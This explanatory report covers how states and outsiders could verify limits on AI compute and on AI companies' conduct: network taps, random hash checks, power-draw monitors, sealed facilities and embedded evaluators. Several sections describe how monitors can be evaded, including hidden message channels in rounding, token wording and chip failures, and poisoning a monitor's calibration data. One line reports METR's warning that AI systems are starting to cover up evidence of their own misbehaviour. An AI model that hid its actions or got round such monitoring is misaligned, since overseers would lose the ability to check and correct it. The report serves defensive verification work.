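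Shavit estimated how many inspections this would take. Suppose the world has ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within a month of its end. They would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If one inspector can handle 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspectors grows in proportion to the stock of chips and shrinks as the forbidden run gets larger. The 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count would require about 470 inspectors, and a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would raise that to more than 4,600.

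The scheme has two serious weaknesses. First, a state that possesses a chip can, with enough effort, defeat the security features that protect the logging software, though Shavit expected most such attacks to leave physical damage that inspectors could find. Second, many older chips lack the necessary security features.

A might also invent a transcript. It knows how it trained the model, and it might use twice the original compute to construct a false history that ends in the same weights. Shavit suggested requiring A to start every run from random weights generated by an agreed procedure, and to commit to its data and settings before training. B could also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does. These measures make forgery harder, but Shavit left open the problem of proving that a transcript is genuine.

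### One scheme from start to finish

Later designs rely less on the chips themselves and more on the cables that connect them to the outside world. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, describes a complete system of this kind in a working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026). It assumes that A and B have the best hackers in the world, but that each will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. One customer's question would pass through the system as follows:

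1. The question enters A's data centre through a cable, and the model's answer leaves the same way. A network tap, a device that copies everything passing along a cable, records both along with all the other traffic.
2. The tap calculates hashes of the traffic and sends B only the hashes. A receives an exact copy of what B receives and repeats the calculation, to make sure that nothing else got out.
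3. A stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which jobs. B now holds a long series of numbers that mean nothing to it, but A can no longer change the records behind them.
4. Some time later, B picks hashes at random. A must put the matching traffic into a sealed facility inside the data centre, together with the model and a description of how the chips ran it.
5. Computers in the facility confirm that the traffic matches the hashes. They run the model again on the same question and compare the result with the recorded answer.
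6. Other programs check whether the job was allowed, for instance whether the model is on an agreed list.
7. If the computers agree on a verdict, the facility releases it. B normally learns only that the records it chose have passed. If one fails, B also learns which.

Country A fails the inspection at once if it cannot produce the traffic that a hash was computed from. If the repeated calculation gives a different answer, A may have lied about the job, or a machine may have made an error. The two countries therefore need an agreed procedure for finding out which happened.

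If the tap only copied traffic, country A could still smuggle the results of secret work out of the building inside ordinary traffic, by choosing the values of unused fields in each packet or varying the gaps between packets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed to prevent most of this. It overwrites the unused fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. If either country chose the random numbers, it could use them to send messages, so each commits to a number of its own, both then reveal them, and the gateway combines the two.

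The gateway is meant to keep A from getting a large result, such as a newly trained model, out of the data centre. It would not stop A from running a secret job inside, and A might still smuggle a large result out by hiding data in the wording of its models' answers. Small results are even harder to stop. A could pretend that a chip had failed partway through an answer and use the moment of failure as a signal. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in a cluster of 200,000 chips, failures at the normal rate could carry about 1,000 bits a day. That is far too slow for a model but enough for a page of text every two weeks, which could describe a valuable research result.

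Passing the check also shows only that A's chips did what A declared. As a reader of Cankaya's overview pointed out, a misaligned model that did harm through permitted channels would still leave records that match their hashes.

### How many records would B have to check?

B can check a tiny fraction of the records and still be likely to catch A, because a single false record is enough. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and B checks *n* of them at random, its chance of finding at least one is:

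chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 1% of records false and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%.

| Share of records that are false | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |

The formula does not include the total number of records, so three hundred checks are as informative about a billion records as about a million if the same share is false.

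The formula assumes that A committed to its records before B chose, that A could not predict the choice, and that every false record fails when B checks it. If a false record fails only half the time, the 95% falls to 78%. The records must also cover everything the chips did, because B cannot draw a job that A never recorded.

A violation of a fixed size is harder to find in a country with more chips, since it makes up a smaller share of the country's computation. Country A's million chips perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> useful operations a year. If each record covers the same amount of computation, a disguised run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would account for 8% of the records, and 37 checks over the year would have a 95% chance of finding it. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would account for only 0.008%, so B would need 38,000 checks for the same chance, or about 100 a day.

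Computers could do 100 checks a day, but false alarms would be a problem. If the software wrongly failed one honest record in a hundred, B would have about 380 false alarms a year and perhaps three real ones. Two readers of Cankaya's overview made this objection. If B learned to dismiss failures as errors, a cheating state would not need to avoid B's samples. The objection is strongest for checks that require judgement, such as whether a conversation was part of a forbidden project, and weaker where B only has to check whether two numbers match.

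### Can B repeat A's calculations exactly?

AI chips often seem to give slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, because they round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A chip running a language model does billions of such additions, many at the same time.

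If B has to tolerate small differences, A can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that A could hide about 0.1 bits in each token of a model's output, even if B repeats the calculations and uses the best statistical tests. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate A could send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which A controls every answer the chips produce, but the leak is much larger than any other they expect through the gateway.

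*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested whether these differences between runs are unavoidable, using ordinary software and models from several developers, including DeepSeek and Mistral. Repeated runs matched in every bit when the type of chip, the software and the number of requests in each batch stayed the same. The only exceptions were a few programs that add the parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, and few modern systems still use them. A would have to record its chips, software and settings, plus the batch size for each step.

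Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates several generations of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor and used it to reproduce the output of a small model, Qwen 3 4B. B might therefore be able to check A's work without owning the same chips. The program is a proof of concept that nobody has optimised for speed.

These results concern inference. Training is harder to repeat, because each step depends on all the earlier ones and a single unpredictable component can keep the rerun from matching the original. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready. That order suits a halt better than pacing, because under a halt B mainly has to confirm that no large training run is taking place, while under a cap it also has to check the size of the runs that A declares.

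A could avoid the sealed facility by using zero-knowledge proofs, which let B check mathematically that a calculation produced a certain result without seeing the private data that went into it. Cankaya's overview treats them as a backup because they are slow. In the best example it cites, one chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model through 2,048 tokens. That may still be fast enough if B checks only a random sample of requests. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, 100 of them could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs succeeded, B could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests were false. However, frontier models are much larger, and current proofs do not reproduce a chip's rounding exactly.

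### Work that A leaves out of its records

Random checks cannot find a job that A never recorded, so B also needs to know whether the recorded jobs account for all the time the chips were running. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, or 240,000 chip-hours a day, and B has confirmed what the chips did for 228,000 of those hours. The other 12,000 equal 500 chips running around the clock, enough to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 58 days. A may say that the chips were idle during those hours, and B needs a way to test that.

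An electricity meter is an obvious candidate, because every operation uses energy. Power consumption follows a simple relation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

B can measure only total energy use. A can change the energy per operation by choosing different number formats, data or voltages, so it could do its declared work with less energy and use the rest for secret work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much work A could hide this way, using measurements of Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, B could not use the meter readings to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chips' declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format.) One schedule designed to evade detection by the meter hid at least 41%.

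B could reduce the upper bound to 5.9% if it could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions. That is much lower, but 5.9% of the capacity of a million H100s still equals 59,000 chips at full speed. Those chips could perform 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about six and a half months and 10<sup>24</sup> in five hours. A real cheat might manage less, because the calculation gives A every advantage at once. Even so, B could not enforce a low cap with electricity meters alone.

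Electrical measurements are much better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained 17 models, ran them (inference) and did other jobs. Their software told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stood out because the chip regularly pauses its heavy calculation to update the model's weights, which briefly lowers the current.

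They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by between 28% and 69%. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even without examples of the disguise being tested. In the fourth, the chip trained only a small add-on to the model and mixed this with ordinary inference. The software caught this 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and an extra rule that looked for the drop in current raised detection to at least 98%.

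A simpler method uses the sensors already inside each chip. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine measurements once a second, including temperature, memory use and power, without slowing the chip down. They identified training about 98% of the time, but only 43% of the time when it was disguised in the way that was hardest to detect. The greater problem is that A's own software reports the readings, so A could send old ones instead of current ones.

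B might not anticipate every disguise. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) therefore trained a program only on permitted work and had it flag everything else. In a day of recordings from one H200, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

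If that false alarm rate held for every chip in a data centre with a million chips, B would get about 114,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run uses thousands of chips at once, so B could respond only when many chips in one place raised alarms together. This would work as long as the false alarms were unrelated, but a harmless software update might trigger alarms on every chip in the building.

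Kimpson also found a way for A to hide training from the monitor. B has to record examples of permitted work on A's chips, and A could secretly train a model during the recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to about half an hour of the recordings that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely. The monitor raised no alarms on permitted work and still recognised undisguised training, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem.

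B could also make large training runs impractical rather than try to detect them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers but not the constant exchange of updates that large-scale training requires. B would not need to see any of A's code. But the limit would also rule out large training runs that the agreement allowed, so A could use it only in data centres that serve customers.

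### Chips and devices made by the other side

Both countries would have good reason to distrust any device that the other had built or could have tampered with. Researchers have sabotaged chips by slightly changing how the silicon is chemically treated during manufacture. This leaves the circuit's layout unchanged and is almost impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya's overview, nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Scher and Thiergart say a computing facility that both sides trust would be hard to achieve.

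Cankaya proposes a design that does not depend on trusting any one supplier's computers. The sealed facility would contain at least three small groups of computers, which A, B and a third party would supply separately. Every group would receive the same data and run the same check, and a result would leave the facility only if all the groups produced it. If the output from B's computers contained A's secrets, it would not match the others' and would stay inside.

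The only parts that both countries must trust contain no electronics. In the simplest kind of splitter, two strands of glass fibre are fused together so that light entering one comes out of both. Countries A and B can each watch the same signal, but neither can alter the other's copy. An inspector can examine the splitter under a microscope.

Re-running a large model takes powerful AI chips, which are far too complex to inspect in this way, so B would pair them with a small, simple computer of its own. This computer would send the customer's question to the AI chips and compare their answer with the one A had recorded. The AI chips would have no access to A's answer, so a sabotaged chip could not fake a match.

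The arrangement still leaks a little information. B's computers could deliberately produce a wrong result, and the disagreement would give B one bit of information about A's data. The two countries would have to agree on how many of these failures to allow before they investigate. Signals could also escape as radio waves or through power cables. In the main data centre, it may be enough to keep these leaks below about 1,000 bits a second. The sealed facility needs a much stricter limit, because B's computers would be handling A's weights, and Cankaya thinks even a few bits could matter. The facility could be as small as three server racks, which would at least make it easier to guard.

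### Six layers of verification

Because any one of these methods might fail, Baker and colleagues recommend using several at once. They think a full version of each of their six layers could verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Log what each chip does | Depends on suppliers that one side may distrust; some chips may need replacing |
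| Network taps | Copy data that passes between chips, for comparison with declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Sensors and re-running | Estimate the total amount of work and repeat part of it | Probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
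| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies between what staff say | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Find violations without the host's help | Hard to prove to third parties |

The layers are useful together because A would have to defeat all of them. Suppose that each has only a 40% chance of catching a particular violation. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them catches it is:

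1 − 0.6<sup>6</sup> ≈ 95%

The calculation assumes that the layers fail for unrelated reasons. If all three technical layers sent their data to the same sealed facility, a flaw in its software could disable them together. The other three layers would then have a 78% chance of catching the violation. The assumption is most plausible when comparing technical layers with human ones, because a software flaw would not stop an engineer from revealing a violation.

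### What exists now

Most of the parts exist in some form, but the only reported attempts to combine them are small pilots.

| Part | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Network taps | Ordinary commercial products, though not secure against a hostile state |
| Recognising training from electric current | Laboratory tests on single chips |
| Repeating inference exactly | Laboratory tests on several types of chip |
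| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Laboratory tests on models much smaller than frontier ones |
| Re-running combined with network taps | Pilot in progress on one rack of chips |
| Gateway that removes hidden messages | Design and a slow software simulation |
| Sealed facility for two rival states | Design only |
| Proof that a training transcript is genuine | Unsolved |

Stock exchanges show that network taps can work on a large scale. Deutsche Börse in Frankfurt has used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. But an exchange does not expect a foreign government to attack its taps. The simulated gateway handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Cankaya and colleagues note that other researchers have built traffic filters that work at the higher speed. They expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much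 as a small team of engineers for a few months.

Amodo is building the pilot on a rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring devices to racks of H100 servers and lets a government-funded team attack them and publish the results, including failures. The designs most need outside tests like this, because nearly all the published experiments come from the people who proposed the methods. The two current-probe studies also both used an H200 that Amodo hosts.

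Nobody yet knows what a full system would cost. Cankaya's target is for it to add less than 10% to the cost of the chips, and ideally less than 1%. Shavit expected operating costs to rise in proportion to the amount of computing, and thought developers would accept an extra 1% much more readily than 20%.

Estimates of the time needed are somewhat firmer. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report, expects workable checks within a few years of a serious effort. One such scheme would need simple, single-purpose devices in data centres and a jointly verified data centre for the confidential calculations. Its outlook is worse for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where inspections would face severe political obstacles. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most methods needed years of research, but that engineers could probably design and test one type of secure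 add-on for existing chips in less than two years.

States that wanted an agreement sooner could make up for some of the missing technology by giving inspectors more access. Inspectors could guard the doors, check the cables and confirm that connections meant to be slow were slow. The host would have to accept more foreigners in its most sensitive buildings. Baker and colleagues also warn that it will probably remain possible to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

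Shih and colleagues, whose paper appeared on 24 November 2026, discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Cankaya's scheme has elements of all three, since it needs guards and inspectors, mathematical commitments, and special equipment in the data centre. The two countries would also have to trust the research behind such tools, and Shih and colleagues consider how to achieve this. If American engineers designed and tested a tap alone, Chinese officials would have as much reason to suspect it as they would an American chip. Engineers from both countries could instead test one together on a small rack of chips running publicly available models, so that neither side put its secrets at risk.

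## How could outsiders check how AI companies work?

Even if country B confirmed that every declared chip in country A did exactly what A said, B would not know how carefully A's companies work. A company might have ignored warning signs during training, rushed its tests, or let a model design most of its successor. The evidence would be in internal messages, test records and employees' memories, so outsiders would have to visit the company, read its documents and interview its staff.

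| Check | What outsiders do | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluation | Work inside the company for months with access like an employee's | Work that the company keeps away from them |
| Audit | Compare what the company did with a written standard | Dangers that the standard leaves out |
| Interviews | Question staff, preferably in private | Anything staff hide or do not know |
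| Incident reports | Collect and investigate companies' accounts of failures | Failures that nobody noticed or reported |
| Shared tests | Put the same tests to models from several companies | Bad behaviour by models that recognise a test |

These checks work better together. If an auditor reads that a company reviews every serious alert within an hour, an interviewer can ask the person on duty last Saturday night whether that happened.

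### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He wants them to report incidents, verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He considers this the key step in making it possible to verify any promise to slow down.

Outside testers usually see much less. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days of remote access to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit. This kind of evidence is enough to form a view of what a model can do, but not of how the company trained it or decided to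 release it.

Anthropic has since named three evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, would test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added METR and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

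Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR, a nonprofit that took no payment for its recent assessment of Anthropic, meets this standard better than Accenture, which makes money by helping businesses adopt AI and is investing alongside Anthropic. Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report.

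### What METR could see and publish

Boero (2026) reported in October, in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can remove the evidence for them, as it did in the November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did that assessment. A METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave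 figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

As with the public measures of progress, the range is too wide to settle an accusation. If A had promised to keep its progress within twice the old rate, A could cite the central estimate as proof of compliance, and B could cite the top of the range as evidence of a breach.

The access was still useful because it showed that Anthropic was less certain, and closer to doubling its research speed, than its public report suggested. In the public risk report, released in August, Anthropic put the speed-up in its research at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up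 of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. Such a disclosure reveals none of the company's secrets and lets readers see how much they are taking on trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would go further and have Congress subpoena the full report, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper.

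People with inside access can also test whether a company's safeguards work. METR's *Updates* records that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Later, another METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. An auditor who only read the companies' descriptions of their monitoring would probably have missed them.

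*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with such ties would probably have to refuse the job. However, METR has harshly criticised Anthropic's risk reports in public, which is some evidence of its independence. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time and would be most tempted to do so when METR had found something serious.

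### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name that Trump had told federal agencies that day to use for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

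1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should prevent models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
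4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. It is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though it leaves open the possibility that laws might eventually follow. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and in November he included embedded evaluators among five principles for a law.

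The accord brings companies that had not made a promise like Anthropic's closer to accepting outside scrutiny. But the person who learns of a danger under the accord reports it to the company's own board, which can legally decide to carry on. China would also have little reason to rely on the accord, because a company that abandoned its auditors would not be breaking any American commitment to another state.

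### Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations inspectors at every American nuclear power plant.

| Outsiders | What lets them in | Can they or their agency order changes? | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluators | The company's invitation | No | The company, and the public after redactions |
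| Auditors under the accord | The company's promise | No | The company's board |
| US bank supervisors | Law | Yes | The bank and the government, mostly in secret |
| Inspectors at US nuclear plants | Law | Yes | Mostly the public |
| IAEA inspectors | An agreement with the state | No | The agency's board of member governments |

The difference in authority is large. American bank examiners have a legal right to look into all of a bank's affairs. The bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, even though mandatory bank fees fund much of the supervision. A similar fee on AI companies would solve the funding problem that Anthropic describes without letting a company hire its own examiners. The nuclear commission normally moves an inspector to another plant within seven years, which addresses the closeness that worries Gyges.

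Even strong powers don't help if nobody uses them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough.

AI evaluators also lack rules like those used by bank supervisors, who can compare a bank's capital with a required ratio. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that the science is not yet mature enough to justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. She says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute.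 She wants companies to publish more of the evidence about risk so that others can develop standards.

Her objection is strongest against claims that a model is safe. Auditors could already check many simpler claims, such as a company's claim that it waited 14 days before its researchers used a new model, or that it kept its monitoring switched on. A first agreement could cover these claims while evaluators worked out how to check the rest.

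### When the evaluator comes from a rival state

Employee-like access is useful because it lets evaluators pursue unexpected leads, such as a surprising remark that points to a document nobody had thought to mention. No government would give a rival's inspectors that freedom inside its leading AI company.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to narrow the access by distinguishing between discovering new facts about an AI system and confirming a claim that its owner has already made. For example, asking what data a company used to train a model is an open question, but checking that it used a particular dataset needs only a yes or no. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries photograph one another's territory from the air, similarly limits what visitors learn by allowing only certified cameras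 with an agreed resolution.

The parties would still have to decide whose citizens do the checking. American evaluators could inspect American companies and Chinese evaluators Chinese ones, with the two governments exchanging results. This would protect secrets best, but each side would have to trust a report that the other government could have influenced. Joint teams, as in MIRI's draft agreement, would be much more convincing but would expose much more secret information. The parties could also recruit people from countries that both sides accept, but few such people have the necessary skills, and many of those who are qualified have worked for an American AI company or hope to.

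International inspectors have faced such disputes too. Under its nuclear deal, Iran accepted inspectors only from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which excluded Americans. In 2023 it barred about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors in the country. An AI agreement could let each party reject a few named inspectors a year, but not whole nationalities or anyone in the middle of an investigation.

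METR can warn the public, but an inspector from B would report to B's government, which might keep a discovery secret and exploit it. A could insist that inspectors send a short verdict to both governments at the same time. If A blocked any evidence, the inspectors could follow METR's rule and state that A had blocked something and whether their verdict depended on it.

Evaluators who know several companies' secrets are an attractive target for spies. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a digital key that gave access to publicly available models, and later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A state's intelligence service would try harder, so evaluators may have to do all their work on the host's computers and take nothing away with them.

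### Which safety work could rivals share?

Countries that cannot share their models might still share ways of testing them. Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of cooperating with a rival on safety. Cooperation could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. How serious these risks are depends on what the countries work on together.

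| Area of cooperation | Main risks |
|---|---|
| Research on verification | Could reveal details of chips and data-centre security; a rival could build in a hidden weakness |
| Common protocols, such as a definition of an AI incident | Little need to share secrets, but a country could push for rules that favour its own companies |
| Shared infrastructure, such as software or computers | A rival could use it to develop stronger AI, or tamper with it |
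| Evaluations | Tests for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers could reveal national-security secrets |

They judge cooperation to be easier on verification research and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not rule out cooperation on those. To guard against hidden weaknesses, they suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

The software that runs a test is safer to share than the test questions, because it need not contain anything sensitive. Britain's AI Safety Institute built one such program, Inspect, and a Singaporean foundation built another, Project Moonshot. An international network of safety institutes has used both in a joint exercise. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon contains clues about how to make one, and a good test of AI research ability would give a rival's developers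 a target to train towards. By contrast, a test of whether a model resists being shut down, or hides its actions from a monitor, would reveal little about weapons and deals directly with loss of control.

Safety methods are riskier to share than tests, because they can also make a model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. In the early 1960s, however, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. It could do this because the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

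A developer that has seen the questions in a shared test can train its model to pass. B could instead write secret questions and have A run them in a sealed facility like the one already described, which would release only the result. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatability would matter even more between rivals, because neither would accept a damaging result that it could not reproduce.

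The easiest first step is probably to agree on what counts as an incident. Existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies don't disclose. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it will be of limited use if one side reports every escape from a test environment and the other reports only those that do damage.

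### Can anyone check a limit on research?

Research is the hardest activity to limit, because a better way to train a model may begin as a few lines of mathematics in somebody's head. Testing it may not take many chips. MIRI's draft would leave a cluster of 16 H100s unregistered, and at the speed assumed earlier, that cluster could finish an experiment of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in under two days.

Scher and colleagues would nevertheless check that draft's restrictions on research, through interviews, whistleblowers and other means. Suppose that A's companies employ 2,000 researchers, 40 of whom secretly work on something forbidden. If B's inspectors interview people at random, the chance that they meet at least one of the 40 is:

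1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>

where *n* is the number of interviews. With 15, about as many as METR held at Anthropic, the chance is 26%, and with 100 it is 87%. But meeting an insider is not enough. If each insider has only a 10% chance of giving the project away, 100 interviews have an 18% chance of exposing it. Interviewing all 2,000 people would raise that to more than 98%, provided that A had not coached the 40 on what to say, which it surely would have. Inspectors would do better to choose people for a reason, such as those who suddenly stopped publishing or moved to a team with no obvious product.

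Honest researchers can also be wrong. METR gave little weight to Anthropic's survey of how much AI was helping its staff, partly because earlier research had shown that people judge this badly. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

Automated AI research should be easier to check than human research, because AI systems can work only on chips, and the company's computers normally record what they do. Inspectors could compare the computing time that models spend on research with an agreed limit, then read a random sample of the records. As AI does more of the research, more of it would be recorded. These checks depend on complete records, and METR's exercises found gaps in the monitoring at both companies it tested. METR has also warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence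 of their own misbehaviour, and wants companies to protect the tools that record this misbehaviour as carefully as critical security systems.

Sceptics have a strong case against banning research outright. Nobody can predict which ideas will matter, and safety research overlaps with work on capabilities, so officials would have to make distinctions that scientists themselves cannot make. Scientists might avoid whole subjects for fear of breaking the ban. American and Chinese researchers also work together more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety, and requiring interviews and permits could drive apart the people an agreement needs most.

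American experience with secret science supports some of these fears. In 1979 the government used the "born secret" doctrine, which MIRI cites as a precedent, to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's writer had no access to classified documents. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published much the same information.

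Another danger is that police would gain a reason to question scientists about their ideas. A government could use such powers against dissidents, and in an authoritarian state nobody could stop it. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would create some new opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone will find that trade-off acceptable, but people who think that much less likely have good reason to reject it.

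Governments have restricted research more modestly. From 2014 to 2017, the United States stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza and related threats more dangerous, but it didn't forbid anyone to think or write about them. An equivalent rule for AI would require approval for large experiments and for the use of AI systems as researchers, but leave theory and publication unrestricted. Some dangerous ideas would get through, but inspectors could check most of what the rule covered.

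## How good must the checks be, and what happens when someone cheats?

No combination of these checks would catch every violation. An agreement can still hold if each government expects cheating to leave it worse off on average.

Suppose that complying is worth 0 to country A. If A cheats and B never finds out, A gains *G*. If B finds out and responds, A loses *P*. When the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth on average:

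(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *P*

A does better to comply if this is below zero, which is the case when:

*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *P*)

| Gain from undetected cheating (*G*) | Penalty if caught (*P*) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100% |

With the heavy penalty in the first row, inspectors could miss almost four in five secret projects and still deter A. The chance of detection is counted over a project's whole life, so weak checks add up. A check with a 2% chance of exposing a project each month has about a 22% chance of exposing it over a year.

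A must also expect B to act on what it finds, because if B does nothing, A keeps its gain. If A thinks B is only 50% likely to respond, the chance of detection needed to deter A doubles, to 40% in the first row. In the second row it would exceed 100%, so no inspections could deter A.

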